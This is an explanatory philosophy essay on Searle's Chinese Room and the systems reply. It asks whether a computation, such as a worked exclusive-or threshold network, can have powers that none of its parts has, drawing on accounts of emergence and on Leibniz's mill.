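# Systems, Parts and Processes: Can a Computation Have Causal Powers That None of Its Components Has?

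## The Chinese Room and the question of what could understand

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand a language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) introduced it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for handling Chinese characters, and people outside take his answers for a Chinese speaker's. Searle held that the man understands none of his answers, and that a computer running the same program would understand nothing either. A common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese although he does not.

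That exchange raises the general metaphysical question of whether a whole, or the activity inside it, can do things that none of its components can do, and whether a computation could have such powers. To make progress on it, we need to know what happens in the room, what thesis Searle meant to refute, and which of several things in the room people mean when they say that something there understands.

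### The room

Searle's immediate target was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. People can answer questions about a story even when it doesn't state the answer. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say that he probably didn't. Schank's program could give answers of this kind because it contained a "script", which was general information about what happens in restaurants.

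Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him how to relate its symbols to the first two batches and which Chinese symbols to hand back. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch the script, the second a story, and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program.

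He also gets stories and questions in English, and answers those in the ordinary way. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers in either language from a native speaker's. Yet in the English case he knows what the sentences mean, and in the Chinese case he is matching shapes. (Searle left the English stories out of his 1990 retelling, which is a pity, because they put understanding and its absence side by side in one person.)

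*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) gives a simpler retelling. Searle has baskets of symbols and a rule book, and a typical rule tells him to take a certain squiggle from one basket and put it next to a certain squoggle from another. Someone hands in characters that mean "What is your favourite colour?" He follows the rules and hands back characters that mean it is blue, though he also likes green a lot, without knowing that either message is about colours.

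Call the man the operator. Call the operator together with the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols the system.

The program was long the least believable part of the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* records that in 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the argument as useless because a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was close to science fiction. Large language models, which came to wide attention in late 2022, have made that objection obsolete. They do not affect the argument itself, because Searle meant it to cover any program.

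### The claim under attack

Searle called his target strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how people understand. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, much as they are for studying the weather. He also accepted that a machine could think, because he held that brains are machines and that they think. He considered it an empirical question whether something made of other materials could think too.

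What he denied is that running a program is *enough*. The word matters, because strong AI as Searle defined it is a very bold thesis. Its adherents do not hold merely that a suitably programmed computer might, for all anyone knows, be thinking. They hold that it must be, because there is nothing more to thinking than running such a program. One clear case of something that runs the program and understands nothing would therefore refute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays the argument out in this way:

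1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

A computing system here is anything, human or otherwise, that can run a program. Critics have attacked the second premise in several ways, and some of them emphasize that "understand" is vague. Searle agreed that it is. He understood English well, French less well and German even less, but he did not understand Chinese at all. He claimed that a programmed computer likewise does not understand any language, even partially.

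A less obvious weakness is that the premises may be about different things. The first is about whatever runs the program, and the second is about Searle. The conclusion follows only if Searle is the thing that runs the program. If the program is instead run by a system made up of Searle, his rule book and his scraps of paper, then his ignorance of Chinese is a fact about one component, and it takes a further argument to show that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese either. Searle had such an argument, but the need for one shows why it matters so much what is supposed to do the understanding.

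### Programs, symbols and meanings

A program is a set of exact rules. One standard way to write it down is as a machine table, in which every line has the form "if the machine is in state *S*<sub>i</sub> and receives input *I*<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state *S*<sub>k</sub> and produces output *O*<sub>l</sub>." A table for a lamp with a push button needs two lines. If the lamp is off and someone presses the button, the lamp turns on; if the lamp is on and someone presses the button, it turns off. A table for conversing in Chinese would be vastly longer, but its lines could have the same form.

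Such a table does not specify what the machine is made of. Searle remarked that one could in principle make a computer from old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills. The relation between an abstract program and the physical system that runs it is called implementation, and a person can be part of that system. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote a chess program in ordinary language for someone to carry out by hand, an arrangement he called a paper machine. The person following the program does not need to know chess, or even that a game is going on. The Chinese Room is also a paper machine, with a program for conversation instead of chess.

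The rules in the room deal only with syntax, meaning the shapes of symbols and the permitted ways of combining them. Semantics is what symbols mean. Logicians routinely keep the two apart. They first define a set of symbols and rules for turning one string into another, and supply an interpretation separately, if at all. Searle's more formal version of his argument rests on this separation. Its premises are that programs are purely syntactic, that minds have semantic contents, and that syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. Searle concludes that no program by itself constitutes a mind or suffices for one.

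Searle used the room to support his claim that syntax does not suffice for meaning, and he added a variation. Suppose the operator gets bored and decides to read the symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking in through the window finds she can read them as predictions about the stock market. The operator is shuffling the same shapes by the same rules under every reading. Searle argued that if the shuffling had a meaning of its own, there ought to be an answer to which meaning it has, and he saw nothing in the shapes and rules that could provide one. This argument has force against a list of rules considered on its own, but less against a physical machine with causal connections to the things its symbols are supposed to be about, since those connections might favour one reading over the others. Several of Searle's critics have argued this way.

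The symbols lack what philosophers call intentionality. Searle defined a mental state as having intentionality if it is about a thing or situation in the world, so the term has no special connection with intending to do something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, whereas a general anxiety may not be about anything. Printed words are also about things, but on Searle's view only because people use them to mean something. He likewise said that any intentionality computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them. Understanding a Chinese story requires intentional states of one's own, such as the belief that the man in the story did not eat his hamburger.

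### Functionalism

Strong AI drew much of its appeal from functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state's type is determined by the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simple example. Pain might be the state that bodily injury tends to cause, that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body and the desire for it to stop, and that leads to wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire gets in the way. In humans, a particular kind of nerve activity may play that role. If something made of silicon plays it in a Martian, then according to the theory the Martian can be in pain too. Philosophers say that different physical states can *realise* the same mental state.

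The early functionalism of the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the states in a machine table, the *S*<sub>i</sub> and *S*<sub>k</sub> above. If understanding Chinese is a matter of having states related in the way some table specifies, then anything that implements the table understands Chinese, even if it is a room with a man in it. This is why a story about a man shuffling paper could seem to refute a whole theory of mind. Stevan Harnad notes in *Searle's Chinese Room Argument* that the thesis is now usually called computationalism, the view that mental states just are computational states.

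Functionalism is a broader doctrine, and the Chinese Room does not obviously refute it. Functional roles normally include relations to sensory stimulation and bodily behaviour, whereas the room only takes in and puts out strings of characters. Georges Rey objected in 1986 that such an isolated system is plainly not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker who sees things and acts on them, so a functionalist need not credit it with a speaker's mental states. This objection seems right as far as it goes, but it saves functionalism by giving up the claim Searle set out to attack, that a conversational program is sufficient for understanding.

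### What might do the understanding

Advocates of strong AI were not careful about what was supposed to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank credited the computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper but credited the program in the text. Searle collected further suggestions from his opponents, who proposed that the operator understands without knowing it, that an unconscious subsystem inside him understands, or that the whole room does.

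The program, taken as an abstract set of rules, cannot be what understands. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed, a program lying on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even a simple addition. Something has to run it. The remaining candidates are the operator, the system, and the process, which is what happens in the system over time as the operator works through the rules.

The system and the process are easy to confuse because both are present whenever the room is answering questions. But suppose the operator stops working and falls asleep at the desk. He, the rule book, the paper and the baskets are all still there, so the system still exists, but the process has ended. When he starts again in the morning, a new run of the program begins in the same system.

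A pump shows the same difference. While switched off, it can still pump, in the sense that it would move water if someone switched it on. The pumping itself, along with any property it has, such as being steady or jerky, lasts only while the motor runs. Here, a system property is one that the enduring whole has and may keep while nothing is happening in it, and a process property is one that an ongoing process has and that ends with the process. These are working labels, not settled terms in the literature.

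Mental life seems to include both sorts. A Chinese speaker still understands Chinese while asleep. A pain, on the other hand, exists only while someone feels it, so a person who can feel pain but feels none at the moment is not in pain. This fits the functionalist example, in which someone is in pain at a given time only if some state of theirs is playing the pain role then.

"Understand" can refer to a standing capacity or to something that happens at a particular time. When Searle ranked his English, French and German, he meant capacities he had whether or not he was reading anything. When he said that he did not understand a word of the Chinese stories, he also meant that something failed to happen as the symbols went by. The two usually occur together in human beings, so the distinction rarely matters, but it matters for the room. The lines of a machine table are conditionals, and a conditional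 can be true of a thing that is doing nothing, as when a lamp that is off would go on if someone pressed the button. A defender of the system can therefore say that the room understands Chinese while the operator is asleep, just as a sleeping speaker does, because it would answer if someone woke him and handed him a question. The same defence is not available for conscious experience. If there were anything it felt like to be the room, it is hard to see how that feeling could continue while the operator slept and the paper lay still.

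So understanding may belong to an enduring system and consciousness to a running process, though the timing alone doesn't prove this. A pump pumps only while certain processes are going on in it, but we still say that the pump does the pumping. Likewise, we say that a person is in pain, not that some process in her is. Pain, too, could belong to the whole system, which would have it only while the right process is going on. Anyone who classes pain as a process property has already rejected that view and needs to give a reason for doing so.

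The point bears on Searle because his statements moved from understanding to consciousness. The 1980 paper is mainly about understanding and intentionality. He opened the 1990 article by asking whether a machine can have conscious thoughts, and in a letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to a March 1990 review, he put his whole position in terms of what causes consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, by 1992 he was identifying intrinsic intentionality, which does not depend on an observer, with conscious intentionality. In 2010 he said the room had shown that implementing a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality.

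The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support that last description. The operator doesn't know Chinese whether or not he is working, and his ignorance is not direct evidence about whether the work in the room gives rise to any experience. Someone could accept that a running program creates understanding but deny that it creates consciousness, or accept that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

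Searle connected understanding to consciousness through the principle that a state has intentionality of its own only if it is at least potentially conscious. The word "potentially" covers cases like a sleeping speaker of Chinese, who is not conscious of her knowledge of the language but could be once she wakes. If the principle is true, a system that could never be conscious could never understand anything. Without the principle, a proof that the room feels nothing would not settle whether it understands Chinese.

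## When a whole has a power that none of its parts has

If the room understood Chinese while the operator did not, a whole would have a property that one of its parts lacks. This is common in ordinary objects. A bicycle, for example, can carry a rider, which its chain cannot do. But wholes get their properties in different ways, and these are easier to distinguish if we look at heaps, circuits and chemical compounds before asking about minds.

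### Sums and arrangements

A heap of stones weighs more than any single stone in it, so it has a property that none of its parts has, though nobody would call that a new kind of property. Max Kistler makes the same point in *The Material Mind* about a person who weighs 70 kg. No proper part of her weighs 70 kg, but her weight differs from her arm's weight only in amount. Her hope that the war will end soon seems to differ in kind from anything her arm has. Being absent from every part is therefore too weak a test of whether a property is new, but a better test is hard to find.

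The philosopher William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, proposed looking at how far a property depends on the organisation of the parts. On his account, a property of a whole is a mere aggregate of the properties of its parts if it meets four conditions:

1. It stays the same when parts trade places, or when equivalent parts from elsewhere replace them.
2. Adding or removing parts changes at most how much of it there is.
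3. It stays the same when someone takes the whole apart and regroups the parts.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

The mass of a pile of rocks meets all four conditions. Rearranging the rocks doesn't change the mass, and adding a rock only increases it. Weighing two halves of the pile separately and adding the results gives the same total, and the rocks don't make one another heavier. The pile's stability fails all four conditions. Swapping a broad rock at the bottom with a pebble from the top may make the pile collapse, though exact duplicates can be swapped safely. Removing one rock can bring down the whole pile rather than only making it less stable. The same rocks stacked in a tall column would fall over, and in any arrangement that does stand, the rocks hold one another up.

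True aggregates are rare. Mass is the only example in Wimsatt's table that he accepts as one, and he adds that the other known cases are also conserved physical quantities, such as net electric charge. Volume is not an aggregate, because salt dissolved in water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Other properties look like aggregates only because people keep the arrangement of the parts fixed without noticing. If several ideal amplifiers are connected in series, the total amplification is the product of their separate amplifications, in any order. But if some of them are connected in parallel, the total depends on which amplifier goes where.

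A property can meet some of Wimsatt's conditions for aggregativity and still depend on how the parts are organised. Kistler's example is a quartz crystal, which stays transparent when molecules trade places or a few go missing, although no single molecule is transparent. He concludes that interaction among the parts matters most, but argues that it isn't enough, because stones in a heap attract one another by gravity and the heap's mass is still an aggregate. This objection seems to overlook part of Wimsatt's fourth condition, which rules out only interactions that affect the property in question. Gravity among the stones does not change the heap's mass by an amount a scale could detect.

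### A network that does what no single unit can

One example from computation is small enough to check completely. A linear threshold unit is a very simple model of a neuron. It takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, and adds the results. If the total reaches a fixed threshold, the unit outputs 1; otherwise it outputs 0.

A unit with two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1 computes OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Raising the threshold to 2 turns it into an AND unit, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Weights of −1 and a threshold of −1 make a NAND ("not and") unit, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1.

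Exclusive-or is the function whose output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Suppose that a single unit could compute it, with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and threshold *θ*. Each line of the truth table would then impose an inequality:

| First input | Second input | Required output | What the unit would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < *θ* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *θ* |
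| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> < *θ* |

Adding the two middle inequalities gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive by the top line, 2*θ* is greater than *θ*, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> is also greater than *θ*, which contradicts the bottom line. Therefore no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four inequalities.

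Three units can do it. Both inputs go to an OR unit and also to a NAND unit, and the outputs of those two go to an AND unit:

| First input | Second input | OR | NAND | AND of the two (network's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This power depends on the arrangement of the units as much as on the units themselves. If the OR and AND units are swapped, the network always outputs 1. If the NAND and AND units are swapped, it computes NAND, which one unit could have done alone. If the NAND unit is removed, the AND unit never reaches its threshold and the output is always 0. Computing exclusive-or therefore doesn't meet Wimsatt's conditions for an aggregate property, as having a mass does.

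The AND unit does not have this power by itself, even though its output is the network's output. It responds when both of its own inputs are 1, which happens exactly when the network's two inputs differ because of how this network is wired. If the AND unit were wired straight to the network's inputs, its output would no longer indicate whether they differ.

The result also depends on what counts as a component. A unit that outputs 1 only when its total is *exactly* 1 could compute exclusive-or by itself. (Two ordinary threshold units would also be enough if the inputs ran directly to the last one as well.) The network's power is no less real for this, but any claim about what "no component" can do assumes a particular way of dividing up the system.

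None of this is mysterious. Wimsatt makes the same observation about an oscillator built by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts does anything like oscillating on its own, yet we can use a theory of the circuit to calculate the frequency and amplitude from the properties of the parts. The biologist Richard Levins, whose classification of systems Wimsatt takes up, noted that we can learn everything about the parts of an engineer's circuit by studying them separately, because connecting them does not change how each one responds.

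So a computation can have a power that none of its components has, if a power is a capacity to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. This doesn't settle whether the network's power causes anything beyond what the three units cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level properties in general have no such additional effects.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers discuss such powers under the name "emergence." Jessica Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) traces the idea to cases in which something depends on an underlying physical configuration but also seems partly autonomous from it. The degree of autonomy matters, and two older accounts show the options.

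John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), distinguished two ways in which causes can act together. In the first, which he called the composition of causes, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. This also covers causes that cancel out, as when a drain empties a reservoir as fast as a stream fills it and each still has its full effect. In the second, which includes chemical combination, the joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and chemists in Mill's day had to try a new combination to learn what it would produce. Mill called the laws that govern such combinations heteropathic, and he held that no one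 would ever deduce the laws of life from the laws of the ingredients alone.

The exclusive-or network breaks Mill's rule about sums. Either input alone turns the output on, and the two together turn it off, although neither counteracts the other as a drain counteracts a stream. Anyone can predict this with pencil and paper. Mill did not distinguish between a joint effect that is not a sum and one that nobody could have deduced. Kistler criticises him for this and proposes to call a property emergent when the law connecting it to the parts is non-linear, whether or not people can explain it. By that standard, the network's power is emergent, and so is much of what ordinary machines do.

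C. D. Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, considered a whole consisting of parts A, B and C in a certain arrangement. He called its behaviour emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how A, B and C behave separately *or in other kinds of whole*. The last phrase matters because, as Broad pointed out, knowledge of separate parts is never enough, even for two taps filling a tank. If the taps share a pipe, each may deliver less water when both are open. One always needs a law about how the parts act together as well, and whether the behaviour is emergent depends on whether people could have learned that law from other cases.

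Someone who had never seen a clock could work out its behaviour from a description of its springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. Broad thought that chemistry might be different. As far as anyone knew in 1925, the only way to discover the properties of silver chloride was to examine a sample. If those properties really were emergent, even a "mathematical archangel" who could perceive atoms directly would have to examine a sample too. Emergent properties would still be regular, because silver and chlorine combined in the right way always produce a compound with the same properties. But the law connecting the compound with its elements would be a basic law of nature, which Broad called "trans-ordinal" because it links one level of organisation with the next.

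Silver chloride turned out to be a poor example for Broad to choose in support of emergence. Kistler describes how quantum mechanics explains the simplest molecule-like system, an ion of two protons and one electron. The ion holds together because its energy, which can be calculated from general laws, is lowest at one particular distance between the protons. No special law for that kind of ion is needed. Kistler infers that Broad's criterion only picks out what the science of a given time cannot explain. That is a little unfair, since Broad allowed that an apparently emergent law might only reflect our ignorance, but chemistry no longer provides much support for his kind of emergence.

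Another of Broad's examples has lasted better. Even if chemistry were completely predictable, he said, the archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like. He could work out how the gas would change the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves, but he could not know that a smell would accompany these changes unless he had smelled the gas or someone had told him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the basic division is now between accounts of weak emergence, which are compatible with physicalism, and accounts of strong emergence, which aren't. Physicalism is the thesis that fundamental physical phenomena wholly constitute and determine everything in nature, and it implies that every fundamental physical effect has a purely physical cause. Defenders of weak emergence hold that wholes have real and distinctive properties, but usually deny that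 these bring fundamentally new powers. Defenders of strong emergence usually hold that some wholes do have such powers, including powers to affect their own parts.

Weak emergence is common in computations. The exclusive-or network has it, since the units and their wiring fix and explain what it does. Large programs often surprise the people who write them, and sometimes the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But every step can still follow from the steps before it, so Broad's archangel could predict the result.

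Strong emergence would require much more. If the network as a whole gained a new power that sometimes changed its output, some unit would have to give an output that its weights and threshold do not account for, and the network would no longer be computing exclusive-or. More generally, a strongly emergent power could not alter the outputs that a program prescribes without stopping the machine from running that program correctly. It might still affect something the program leaves open, such as how warm the machine gets. Or the running program might give rise to an experience, under a basic law like the one Broad supposed for the smell of ammonia. That experience would be emergent in Broad's sense, but showing that it could affect anything would take a further argument.

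A basic law of this kind would not make strong AI, as Searle defined it, true either. If getting from the program to a mind required an extra law of nature, having a mind would take more than running the program.

### Composition and division

The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole must have some property because all its parts have it. Every stone in a heap may be small, but the heap may be enormous. The fallacy of division runs in the other direction, as when someone infers from the size of the heap that its stones must be large. Yet many inferences of both kinds are perfectly good. If every part of a desk is inside the room, then so is the desk. It depends on the predicate:

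| Predicate | If every part has it, must the whole? | If the whole has it, must every part? |
|---|---|---|
| has mass | yes | yes |
| is inside the room | yes | yes |
| weighs more than a gram | yes | no |
| weighs less than a kilogram | no | yes |
| is stable | no | no |
| computes exclusive-or | no | no |

Kistler uses the philosopher David Armstrong's term "homeomerous" for properties that always pass from a whole to all its parts. Having mass is one of them, at least for ordinary objects. Where a property is a sum, we can also make reliable inferences about amounts, because a part cannot weigh more than the whole. But predicates about what something does because of its organisation generally do not carry over from whole to parts or from parts to whole. For example, connecting three exclusive-or units in the pattern used above does not produce an exclusive-or network, because the last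 unit would receive the same signal twice and always output 0.

For the Chinese Room, the important inference is from the parts lacking a property to the whole lacking it. This inference is safe only if the whole could not have the property unless some part had it too. Mass meets this condition, but computing exclusive-or does not, because a whole may compute it even if no part does. So anyone who argues that the system cannot understand Chinese because nothing in it understands Chinese has to show that understanding is like mass in this respect. Searle could hardly have appealed to a general ban on new properties in wholes, because he classed consciousness as a "causally emergent" property of systems.

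None of this shows that the system understands, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. No stone in a heap can sing, for example, and the heap can't sing either. The network shows only that Searle's side can't conclude that the system doesn't understand just because none of its parts does.

### Leibniz's mill

The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) used a thought experiment much like Searle's to argue that no machine could perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it from section 17 of his *Monadology*. Leibniz imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk around inside it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another", and nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that we must look for perception in a simple substance, one without parts,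 and not in a machine.

This argument is weak if it rests on what the visitor fails to see. Imagine an exclusive-or network in which each unit is the size of a house. No single unit computes exclusive-or, so a visitor who inspected them one at a time could conclude that nothing there computes it. The visitor would have to follow the wiring through all four combinations of inputs to discover that the whole network does.

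But Leibniz's complaint was about explanation as well as sight. Once the visitor has traced the four cases, nothing is left to explain about how the network computes exclusive-or, because computing it consists entirely in giving the right outputs. Leibniz held that perception is different, and that tracing shapes and motions would never explain it. Broad's archangel, who knows everything about the nose except the smell, illustrates the same claim. A functionalist would reply that perceiving also consists in playing a certain causal role, so a visitor who had traced enough of the machine would have explained it. Walking through the mill cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides agree about what the visitor would find and disagree about whether it would be enough to explain perception.

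Even if Leibniz was right that a machine's workings cannot explain perception, it would not follow that the machine lacks perception. Mill thought that nobody could predict from the properties of gelatine and fibrin that a tongue made of them would taste anything, but he did not doubt that tongues taste. Broad thought that smells depend on the movements of particles under laws that nobody could deduce from anything more basic. Leibniz needs the further premise that a machine can have no property that its workings fail to explain. His belief that nothing is so without a sufficient reason gave him grounds to accept that premise, but someone who believes in strong emergence will reject it.

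If Leibniz's mill argument proved that machines cannot perceive, it would also prove that brains cannot. A visitor walking through an enlarged brain would see neurons squirting chemicals at one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, but would find no experiences. Leibniz could accept that brains cannot perceive, because he held that perception belongs to a simple substance, but Searle could not, because he held that brains are machines that think.

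David Cole, a philosopher who published a reply to Searle in 1984, went further and imagined that his own neurons were conscious. They would be aware of firing and releasing chemicals at their neighbours, and would probably find it absurd that all this activity added up to somebody who understood English. If they thought only in Chinese, they would be wrong to conclude that Cole knew no English. His example assumes that there is a person who understands, so it cannot show that there is one in the Chinese Room. But it gives a reason to distrust a component's opinion about what the whole can understand, and the room's operator is a component.

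## The systems reply and Searle's memorised room

Before Searle published the Chinese Room argument, he had tried it out on audiences at several universities, and some of them gave him the systems reply. They credited understanding to the man together with his ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and "data banks" of Chinese symbols. Searle labelled the reply "Berkeley", after the place where he had heard it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Yale.)

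Searle found it hard to believe that anyone seriously held the systems reply. He thought that only someone in the grip of an ideology would suppose that a person who doesn't understand Chinese and some bits of paper could together form a system that does. Many people did hold the view, though in different versions.

### Two claims in one reply

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) retells the story with a larger role for the other components. His room has a blackboard with a number on it, say 17. When a slip of Chinese writing comes under the door, the operator takes book 17 from the library and looks up the squiggles. For whatever is already on his scratch pad, the book lists how to change the pad, what to write on the slip he sends out, and which number to put on the blackboard next, perhaps 193. He does the job of a computer's central processing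 unit, the chip that carries out the instructions, and the pad serves as the computer's memory. This chip is one of many in a computer. Block expects that the processors of thinking computers, if we ever have them, will be unthinking parts of things that think.

Block then splits the systems reply into two claims. The negative claim is that the operator's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. The positive claim is that the system does understand Chinese. A person can accept the negative claim and reject the positive one, because the negative claim only denies that the inference from the operator to the system is valid.

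That was the position of the philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, which came out in 1993. He reduced Searle's original argument to one premise and a conclusion:

- Premise: handling symbols, however many, does not enable the operator to understand the Chinese input.
- Conclusion: the operator's handling of symbols, however many, does not enable the system to understand the Chinese input.

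Searle's conclusion is about something that his premise doesn't mention. Copeland compares the argument with an inference about a company's cleaner. The cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, but it doesn't follow that the company never has. (Block borrows the example and changes the pyjamas to uranium.) Copeland's complaint is that Searle hasn't shown that the system doesn't understand Chinese. He doesn't claim that it does, and he agrees with Searle that simply asserting this begs the question. He also thinks that a machine running Schank's program would understand nothing.

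Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a later version of the comparison, in which an organisation has taxable assets in Japan and its clerk has none. He says that the law creates companies to stand in for individuals, and that nothing like this is true of the room. This would be a good objection if Copeland were using companies to argue that the room understands, but he only needs an argument of the same form with a true premise and a false conclusion. The exclusive-or network would work just as well, and it doesn't involve company law.

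Damper also doubts that Copeland's position differs much from the systems reply, since many who give that reply mean only that understanding *could* belong to the whole. If so, they and Copeland agree. Still, an example is enough to prove the negative claim, while the positive claim requires some account of why a system like this would understand anything.

### The Chinese gym

By 1990 Searle was also arguing against connectionism, the programme of explaining or building minds with networks of simple units. The units excite and inhibit one another, much as the threshold units of the exclusive-or network do, and training gradually adjusts the weights of their connections. No processor works through a list of rules. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had suggested that such networks escape the Chinese Room argument.

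In response, Searle replaced the room with a gym full of men who speak only English. Each man does the work of a unit or a connection, and together they answer Chinese questions correctly. Nobody in the gym knows any Chinese, and Searle added that the gym as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

Copeland describes how the men might simulate a neural network. They hand one another plastic tokens, green for excitation and red for inhibition, and the number of tokens passed represents the weight of the connection. Each man has a list of whom to give tokens to and how many. During training, a trainer shouts out corrections to the lists.

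Under these rules, three players can act out the exclusive-or network while two more supply the inputs. Each supplier whose input is 1 gives the first player a green token and the second player a red one. The first player passes on a green token if he has received any. The second passes on a green token unless he has received two red ones. The third raises his hand if he gets two green tokens, which happens exactly when the inputs differ. No player has the job of computing exclusive-or, and none needs to know that anyone is computing it.

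So the fact that nobody in the gym understands Chinese does not imply that the gym doesn't, and adding more players would not improve the inference. The Churchlands had already pointed out this mistake, and Copeland thought it was even easier to see here than in the room. Searle's remark about the gym as a whole goes beyond the players' ignorance, but it is exactly what his opponents deny, and the gym story gives no independent reason to believe it.

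The second gap Copeland finds is that the gym at most simulates a network, whereas Searle wants a conclusion about the network itself. Searle often warned that a simulation can lack the powers of the thing it simulates, since a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet. If he is right, the gym could fail to understand Chinese even though the network it simulates understands it.

Copeland allows one exception. An exact simulation of a computation is that computation, so if the exact simulation doesn't understand, neither does the original. He denies that a crowd passing tokens in a gym could exactly simulate a network with perhaps a thousand million million connections. If we stipulate that they could, we are imagining a world so unlike ours that we should put little trust in our feeling that the gym would understand nothing.

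This last point is of limited help to believers in strong AI, who think that the right computation is sufficient for understanding. They still have to say that an exact gym would understand Chinese, however far-fetched the gym is, and can add only that our sense of its absurdity is poor evidence.

Searle had another argument against networks. An ordinary serial computer can compute whatever a parallel network can, so the man in the room could do the network's computations by himself, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this argument again relies on a single operator, so it brings back the gap between what he understands and what the system understands.

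### The memorised room

Searle did have an answer that was meant to close that gap. It goes as follows:

1. The operator memorises the ledger and the data banks and does all the calculations in his head. He can now leave the room and work outdoors.
2. There is nothing in the system that isn't in him, so the system is part of him.
3. He still understands no Chinese.
4. Therefore the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

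When the man memorises the room and works outdoors, Searle infers that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system inside him doesn't either. This differs from the inference Copeland compared to the cleaner and his company, in which Searle argued that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the man, who is only part of it, doesn't. Copeland points out that the new inference requires the general principle that if *X* cannot do something, then no part of *X* can do it. He calls this the part-of principle and complains that Searle never says why we should believe it.

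The principle that a whole can do whatever one of its parts can do is false in general. For example, a man's tooth can fit into a matchbox even though the man can't. But Searle needs the principle only for understanding, where it has some appeal, because it seems that if part of me understood Chinese, I would too.

Searle might avoid the part-of principle by saying that the operator is the system, rather than that he contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his answer in roughly those terms. One thing can't both understand Chinese and fail to, so if the operator doesn't understand it, the system wouldn't either. But the operator existed before he memorised anything, and he would survive forgetting all of it, which the memorised system would not. He also understands English stories that play no part in the Chinese program. So the system is at most part of him, and the argument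 still depends on the part-of principle.

In Copeland's counterexample, fanatical AI researchers kidnap a man and strap him down in a cellar under their laboratory. Without damaging his brain or impairing any of his abilities, they imprint a program on a small area of his cortex and wire it to a keyboard and a screen. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man sees the formulas on the screen but doesn't understand them. So a part of him can prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

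Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems in tense logic, even if he sincerely denies it. But then such a denial would no longer settle what a person can do, and Searle relies on the operator's denial that he understands Chinese.

Damper finds the kidnapping too far-fetched to be of much use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a less far-fetched example from a 2002 paper by Copeland, in which modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a ball can't solve a tensor equation. But Searle could accept both examples and restrict his principle to understanding. He might say that a piece of cortex, like a pocket calculator, can do sums without understanding them.

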